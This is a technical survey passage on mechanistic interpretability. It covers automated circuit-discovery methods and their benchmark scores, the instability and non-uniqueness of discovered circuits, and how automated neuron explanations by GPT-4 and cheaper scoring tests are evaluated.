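Gradient estimates score each edge in the intact model, so they miss what happens when many edges are gone. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, instead searches for the whole circuit at once. Like Subnetwork Probing, it uses gradient descent to adjust masks that mix clean and corrupted activations, but it gives a mask to every edge rather than every component. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, with each method removing about 96.6% of the edges:

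| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning also recovered both tracr circuits perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues then used 32 H100 processors to apply it to CodeLlama-13B, on logic problems such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". A circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy on prompts with an instruction, close to the full model's 82%. A circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25% on prompts with worked examples, compared with the full model's 89.25%. The circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model solves the problem in much the same way with either prompt. Even so, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a tenth of the prompts.

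All these methods start again for each new behaviour. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single network, MechRL, to prune circuits. It begins with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, and at each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the edges out of one component, or stops. The reward increases as the circuit shrinks, with a large penalty if the circuit's predictions drift too far from the model's. Khadka trained the network on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, then froze it and tested it on seven others. For the "isn't he" prompts it found a circuit of 628 edges that removed 99.7% of the KL divergence caused by cutting every edge. For a simple syllogism it needed 1,175 edges and removed 82.6%. A short period of further training improved most of these circuits, but ACDC's were still smaller on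 nine of the ten behaviours compared. MechRL has not saved computation so far either. Its initial training took about 600,000 forward passes, and the further training took about 40,000 for each new behaviour, twice as many as ACDC's most compute-intensive search. Khadka has established that some skill at pruning carries over between behaviours.

### Normalised faithfulness

Researchers first scored faster circuit searches by how much their results overlapped with circuits found by hand, but a new behaviour has no such circuit to compare against. Overlap can mislead even when one exists. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared GPT-2 small's circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits' components overlapped by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals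 circuit recovered only 20% on categories.

They therefore recommend measuring faithfulness directly. To compare tasks with different metrics, they normalise it:

F = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" and "corrupted" are the full model's scores on the two kinds of prompt, and "circuit" is the score when only the circuit's edges carry clean information. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on clean prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.9 has F = 2.4/3 = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the effect. A circuit that scores 5 has F = 4.5/3 = 1.5.

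A value above 1 means the circuit scores higher on the task than the full model. This can happen if the search leaves out components that lower the score, such as the negative name movers in IOI. As an explanation of the model, a circuit with a value of 1.5 is as far off as one with a value of 0.5.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, uses this formula to compare methods under the same conditions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and each is used only for tasks on which it is at least 75% accurate.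 The benchmark specifies the corrupted inputs and keeps some test prompts private.

MIB tests each method on circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and computes two scores from the curve of F against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If F were 0.5 for half of the range and 1.5 for the other half, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.5. CMD is therefore the better guide to whether a circuit explains the model.

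A selection of CMD scores on the private prompts shows how the methods rank:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, corrupted inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
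| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not run |

EAP-IG is close to perfect on IOI and arithmetic, but plain EAP does as well or better on the Llama question-answering tasks. The last row comes from the shared task, an open competition in which three teams entered eight methods. Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. Their results were slightly better than EAP-IG's in some columns but much worse on multiple choice. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning, which gave the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43. A value that far above 1 means their circuits greatly exaggerated the behaviour.

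MIB also includes InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to carry out known programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that such models are needed because there is no established way to prove which circuit is correct in an ordinary transformer. On InterpBench, where higher is better, EAP with corrupted inputs scored 0.73. EAP-IG scored 0.81 when it blended activations and 0.71 when it blended inputs.

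Another weakness of both area scores is that they give most of their weight to large circuits, so circuits small enough for a person to study barely affect the result. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out that the range from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. They propose giving small circuits more weight and also testing whether removing a circuit destroys the behaviour without damaging other tasks.

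Their own method, JuntaLearner, addresses the backup heads that distort scores when heads are patched one at a time. When they patched the name movers in GPT-2 small as a group, the effect was only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, because the backups took over. Holding later components at their clean values prevents this, and the effects were then 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. JuntaLearner patches whole sets of heads, often with some later heads held fixed, and learns which sets matter most. On MIB's public test prompts, it achieved a better CMD than the circuits released with the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). No method is clearly best overall. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which changes how gradients pass through a model's nonlinear parts, had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and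 the second-best on the other two, compared with MIB's original methods.

Nearly all of these methods depend on well-chosen corrupted prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) search without them by comparing gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt and looking for the directions that the paraphrases share. On twelve tasks, their rankings roughly matched or beat those of the EAP methods, though they still used corrupted activations to check the results. They tested only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

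The largest model in any of these studies is still CodeLlama-13B, which Bhaskar and colleagues searched in 2024. The MIB and JuntaLearner studies used models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the study of the second-order correction used models with up to 9 billion. Researchers at Anthropic have used gradients to trace computations in the much larger Claude models, but their attribution graphs connect learned features instead of attention heads and MLP layers.

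## Whether a discovered circuit is stable and unique

A faithfulness score describes one circuit, found with one set of prompts. If researchers repeat the search with slightly different prompts, they often get different edges. The search may be unreliable, the model may handle the two sets of prompts differently, or both sets of edges may carry out the same computation.

### How much the scores vary

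The effect of patching one edge on one prompt is an exact number. But a circuit should cover a whole class of prompts, so researchers average the effects over a sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this average as an estimate of

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)],

where S is the change in the metric from patching edge e, x is a clean prompt, x′ is its corrupted version, and E is the average over all prompts of that kind.

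They patched every edge in GPT-2 small separately for each IOI prompt to see how much the effects differ between prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, and for EAP's gradient estimates it was often larger than the mean. When the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the typical error to 5% of the mean. But a search either keeps an edge or drops it, so even a small error can change the decision for edges near the cutoff.

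They measured the consequences with the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times and repeated the search each time, using IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average index was 0.561, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

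New datasets from the same source gave a higher average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so it has less variety than a new dataset.

The circuit found also depends on the search settings. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges, and another, which combined scores across prompts differently and used different replacement values, returned 10. The two circuits shared only three edges.

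The low overlap between these circuits is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, because many of these reproduced it poorly. On average, the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues compared search settings on IOI in the same Llama model, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts.

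### Moving a circuit to other prompts

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) changed the prompts more deliberately, writing 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt describes which item is in each box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the item in one of the boxes. Variants of a task require the same kind of answer but differ in complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, an IOI sentence can mention two people or three.

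For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They then measured its faithfulness on 200 test prompts from another variant. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The results cover GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
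|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies about three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some of the failures on entity binding were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for retrieving the first item in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

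A circuit may transfer in only one direction because the mechanism for a harder variant of a task includes the one for an easier variant, so one-way transfer does not necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two numbers, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

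Rai and colleagues also showed that a search can merge two mechanisms without any drop in faithfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model appears to handle these tasks differently. They then ran one search on an equal mixture of both tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore not notice if the model used two mechanisms for a single task.

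As a remedy, they propose grouping the prompts by their edge scores and then finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs with no transfer, the grouping mostly separated the two variants, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than a random split.

Edge overlap would have been a poor substitute for these transfer tests. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer, 0.55 for those with one-way transfer, and 0.54 for those with two-way transfer.

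### Different edges with the same function

If overlap is a poor guide to function, many differences between circuits may be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a task where the required computation stays the same. The prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model must predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a control that mixed them, and ran ACDC three times for each condition, with fresh words every time. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

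In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet the circuits' accuracy on test prompts from another run was 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on their own prompts, depending on the model.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, with average Jaccard indices of 0.366 and 0.385 respectively in the largest model. The researchers tested whether the model has special edges for rare or common words by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the added edges were hardly more useful for the band in which ACDC had found them.

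They also patched the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

A test that never detects different mechanisms would also give these results, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule.

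This is a good reply to Méloux and colleagues when the unstable circuits are faithful. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band, and removing a circuit left accuracy at or near zero. Such circuits can differ in most of their edges and still describe the same mechanism. The reply does not apply to circuits that disagree with the model on 44% of prompts, because these do not reproduce the behaviour.

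It has less force against Rai and colleagues, who measured transfer directly and found that it often failed. Making words rarer leaves the copying rule unchanged, whereas finding the eighth item in a list may require computation that finding the first does not. Some transfer was imperfect even in the copying task. In the largest model, circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rare words, while circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

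The study could also have missed finer differences. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the test showing it. The same head can also do different things on different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which a name mover head carried different signals for different IOI sentence templates.

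### AND gates, OR gates and backups

Redundancy in the model is one reason circuits are unstable. ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable heads, and a small change in the prompts may determine which. Chen and colleagues analyse this by treating each component as a logic gate. Suppose component C receives input from A and B, where a clean input is 1 and a corrupted one is 0. They consider three possibilities: C needs both inputs to be 1 (AND), C needs at least one to be 1 (OR), or C adds their contributions (ADDER).

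The output of C changes as follows when noising corrupts one of two clean inputs, or denoising restores one of two corrupted inputs:

| Gate | Corrupt one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising therefore detects the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising detects those of OR and ADDER gates. Researchers can classify the edges by running both searches. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

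The analysis also explains why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits will tend to leave out backup edges. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every edge into the OR and ADDER gates, but only one into each AND gate.

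Chen and colleagues checked the classification on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one edge into an OR gate had little effect. AND gates typically combined heads with different functions, unlike OR gates.

They then tested whether searching in both directions makes circuits more stable. They ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the combined search reduced this count by an average of 22 for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning. These reductions are small compared with the size of the circuits, but they show that some of the instability comes from OR gates.

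The results depend on real components behaving roughly like one of the three gates. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which is on when exactly one input is on, does not fit. Corrupting one of two clean inputs or restoring one of two corrupted inputs switches it on, so the method would label it an ADDER. The two searches also need to keep similar numbers of edges. Otherwise, some ADDER edges will appear in only one circuit and get the wrong label.

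Removing edges in combination is a more direct way to find backups, but there are far too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head counts as one unit, which gives about 528 million pairs. Finding a component with three backups would require testing groups of four.

### Networks small enough to search completely

Even with perfect measurements, there might be no single correct circuit. Checking this requires examining every candidate, which is impossible in a language model. The number of subgraphs of GPT-2 small, counting every set of edges, has 9,781 digits.

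Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead trained tiny networks. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly. They listed the network's circuits and tested each one alone. Many computed XOR with zero error.

For each of these circuits, they then looked for interpretations that assign a logic gate to each neuron. An interpretation must specify which activations count as 0 and which as 1, and each neuron's value must always match the output of its assigned gate. Most circuits allowed several valid interpretations. This is possible because XOR can be built from simpler gates in more than one way. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" have the same outputs but different intermediate steps.

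They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still matched. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and each matched several different groups of neurons.

The enumeration proves non-identifiability, meaning that the usual criteria do not always identify a single explanation, since one counterexample is enough. The experiments do not show how often this happens in large language models, because they used simple Boolean functions and explanations made of logic gates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides evidence that it also happens in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, the researchers compared only a sample of circuits, and they could not tell whether the model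 has several independent pathways or whether ACDC kept different parts of one.

All the weights of the XOR network are known, so only the simplified description of its computation is ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each one gives correct predictions or lets them control the model. Researchers who want a single explanation would need stricter criteria.

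Stricter criteria might require a lot of computation to check. Méloux and colleagues, citing an analysis by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, say that enumerating all circuits is computationally intractable in complex models. Chen and colleagues similarly say that testing combinations of components turns circuit discovery into an "NP problem", though this label alone does not show that a problem is hard, because NP also contains easy problems. Intractability results normally concern the worst case and assume that P ≠ NP, so a fast method might still work well on the networks that training produces. Such a method might find a good circuit, but researchers would usually have no guarantee that it was the smallest or the only one.

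### Testing circuits against an ideal

Researchers can still test whether a given circuit has the properties they want. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
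- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits that earlier studies had used to evaluate ACDC:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracr, proportion | pass | pass | pass |
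| tracr, reverse | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that passed every test came from compiled programs, where the correct circuit was known in advance. The four circuits from trained transformers, including the two best-known ones, each failed at least one test. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

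The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit would fail if it scored slightly lower than the model on every prompt, even if the difference were too small to matter. Each test assumes that the circuit has the ideal property and rejects this only if the data contradict it, so a pass may just mean that there were too few prompts to reveal a problem.

### The faithfulness threshold

The size of a circuit depends heavily on how faithful it has to be. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this for IOI in two versions of GPT-2 small. One had received further ordinary training. The other had received adversarial training, in which small changes to the token embeddings make the text harder to predict. Both were more than 99% accurate on the task. Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG and recorded the first circuit size,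 out of a fixed list, that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

For the ordinary model, raising the requirement from 85% to 95% enlarges the circuit from 3% of the edges to almost half. The threshold also determines which model seems simpler. At 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, but at 95% its circuit is eight times larger than the other model's. A better ranking might reach 95% with fewer edges, so these may not be the minimum sizes.

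Faithfulness also depends on what the researchers leave intact. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry clean information. A source-level test is more lenient because if a component has at least one selected edge, all its outgoing edges stay clean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two tests on the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the source-level test for the smallest model and 85 points higher for the largest. Much of the accuracy in the source-level test therefore came from edges that ACDC had not selected.

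### What a faithful circuit shows

Suppose a circuit recovers 90% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on a set of IOI prompts. This supports only the claim that, on average over prompts like these, the selected edges are enough to reproduce 90% of the model's preference for the right name when all other edges carry values from the chosen corrupted inputs. Different corrupted inputs would remove different information, so they would test a different claim.

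The claim also concerns an average, so the circuit may fail on particular prompts, even ones that look ordinary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the published IOI circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. To claim that the circuit also explains sentences with three names or in the passive voice, researchers need to test it on those sentences.

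To show that the model depends on these edges, researchers have to remove them and see the behaviour disappear. To show that an edge is a stable part of the circuit, they should find it in repeated searches. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Showing that the model has only one mechanism for the task is much harder, since a faithful circuit may combine two mechanisms or leave out a backup.

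## Explaining neurons by predicting when they fire

A circuit may include an MLP layer with thousands of neurons, but knowing that the layer matters does not explain what those neurons respond to. The traditional way to find out is to read the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and look for something they have in common. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that this took an expert about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, would take more than 18,000 hours.

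Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons and devised a way to grade the descriptions automatically. A good description should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict where it will fire in a new text.

### From activations to a score

The procedure uses three models. The subject model contains the neurons, the explainer writes the descriptions, and the simulator makes the predictions. Bills and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, as the subject and GPT-4 in both of the other roles. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe it, the procedure for each neuron goes as follows:

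1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the subject's training data through the subject, and record the neuron's activation at every token. Select the five excerpts with the highest activations.
2. Set negative activations to zero and scale the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Give the explainer the five excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
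4. Give the simulator this description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and ask it to predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation score.

In step 4, the software averages the numbers from 0 to 10, weighting each by the probability the simulator gives it, rather than taking the most likely number. If GPT-4 gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4, the predicted activation is 6.

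Most neurons fire rarely, so five new excerpts chosen at random may contain no activations, which leaves the correlation undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed a "top-and-random" score, using five random excerpts and five that strongly activate the neuron. This score is steadier but favours explanations that cover only the neuron's strongest responses.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron fires on the word "stop" when it follows a word like "don't". The text is "Don't stop at the bus stop", and each word counts as one token. One explanation is "the word 'stop' after a negation", and a broader one is "the word 'stop'". These numbers are invented:

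| Token | Real activation | Predicted from the good explanation | Predicted from the broad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| at | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With aᵢ for the real activations, pᵢ for the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²).

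The real activations average 2, and their squared deviations add up to 66. For the good explanation, the predictions average 1, their squared deviations add up to 30, and the products in the numerator add up to 42. The score is 42/√(66 × 30) = 0.94. The predictions are too low at the first "stop", but this doesn't by itself lower the score because correlation doesn't depend on scale. For the broad explanation, the squared deviations of the predictions add up to 48 and the products add up to 30, so the score is 30/√(66 × 48) = 0.53.

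The broad explanation does worse only because this text happens to mention a bus stop. If the last word were "station" and the neuron didn't fire on it, both explanations would give the same six predictions and score 0.94. Bills and colleagues found a real "don't stop" neuron, and noticed that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* calculates how easily the scoring can miss this kind of error. If a share p of all excerpts contains the false trigger, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "stop" without a negation, the chance is about 0.5%, so an over-broad explanation can easily get a perfect score.

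### The scores in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues published an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. Most scores were low, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. Predictions with a correlation of 0.15 account for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. OpenAI's summary of the work reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts about 1,700 in the released data, less than 1% of the total.

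OpenAI describes most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. The website for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows how much harder some later neurons are to explain. For a neuron in layer 5, GPT-4 gave nearly the same explanation, words ending in "amy", with several different prompts. For a neuron in layer 42, GPT-4's explanations included "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" and "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions".

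To find neurons that respond to more than single words, Bills and colleagues compared their explanations with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on each token. If the table predicts a neuron's activations poorly, the neuron probably depends on context. They found neurons that respond to similes this way, for example.

Human contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's scores improved when it proposed possible counterexamples, saw the neuron's real activations on them, and then revised its explanation. More capable explainers also did better, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Scores also rose when Bills and colleagues trained subject models whose neurons used different nonlinear functions.

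The most discouraging result is that explanation scores fell sharply in larger subject models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. OpenAI wants to use interpretability to find safety problems in its largest models, where this trend suggests the method would work worst. Better explainers might make up for some of the loss, but subject models are growing as well.

Some of the scores may be low because neurons are the wrong unit to explain. Bills and colleagues tried searching instead for directions that are easier to explain. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions. After repeating this several times in layer 10, they reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in that layer. The comparison favours the directions,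 since the search optimised them for the same score used to judge them. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are the right unit to explain.

### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

A high correlation does not guarantee that the predictions are accurate in the ways that matter to the model. To check this, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the subject's next-token predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the resulting ablation score as

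1 − E[JSD(simulated, real)] / E[JSD(mean, real)].

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The numerator is the average divergence between the subject's normal predictions and its predictions when the neuron's activations are replaced with the simulated ones. The denominator is the same average when they are replaced with the neuron's mean activation. If the simulation changes the predictions by 0.005 on average and the constant value changes them by 0.020, the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one only as good as the constant scores 0.

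Ablation scoring is a stronger test than correlation because it intervenes on the model, but it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and used it for most of their work. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the explanation predicts the activations well enough to replace them, not what the rest of the model does with them.

They also considered whether an explanation might work like a coded message, helping GPT-4 predict a neuron's activity in a way that people cannot understand. They therefore asked people to compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

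### Limits of a short description

The first of four limitations listed in OpenAI's summary is that the explanations are short, while a neuron's behaviour may be too complex to describe in a short phrase. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may fire on a single concept that people have no word for.

The explanations also don't describe how the neuron affects the rest of the model. A neuron that fires on full stops could help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

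The explanations also don't cover what causes the neuron to fire. GPT-4 bases them only on a correlation between text and activations, so an explanation with a high score may fail on text unlike the excerpts used to test it. A later audit of the high-scoring explanations found many such errors.

The last limitation is the cost of running GPT-4 on every neuron. This has changed the most since 2023.

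### Cheaper prompts and scores

Lee and colleagues began by revising the explainer's prompt. Listing every token with its activation makes the text hard to read and about four times as long. Their best alternative shows the ordinary text followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fires strongly. This reduced the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The clearer format mainly helped the weaker explainer model, GPT-3.5, whose average score on random GPT-2 XL neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. GPT-4's score hardly changed, from 0.121 to 0.124.

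They also rated explanations themselves, looking at the neurons' activations in OpenAI's online viewer without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. For neurons that were easier than average to explain, GPT-4's explanations received about 4.4 out of 5 with either prompt, yet such neurons scored only about 0.23 in their simulations. An explanation can evidently seem right to a person looking at examples and still be a poor basis for predicting activations token by token.

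Scoring costs far more than explaining, because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. The problem became more pressing when researchers began to apply the method to sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of features. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source AI tools, developed two cheaper tests in 2024:

- **Detection:** a model reads the explanation and decides which of several whole passages activate the feature. The test uses 50 activating passages, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 20 random ones that do not activate it.
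- **Fuzzing:** a model sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In 50 of the 70 passages the marks are correct, and in the other 20 they are on the wrong tokens.

EleutherAI estimated what each step would cost for a million features at July 2024 prices:

| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing explanations | $160 | $3,400 |
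| Detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

The estimated total cost for 1.5 million features of GPT-2 was $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from the new tests. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet both explains and scores the features, a million features cost about one-seventeenth as much with detection as with simulation.

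The scores that take less compute had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the two do not measure quite the same thing. Fuzzing also had a serious flaw, because the scoring model almost never spotted incorrectly marked passages, though it usually accepted correctly marked ones.

EleutherAI also found that explanations based only on the passages with the strongest activations were too narrow. Explanations based on passages from the whole range of activations did better on the weaker ones.

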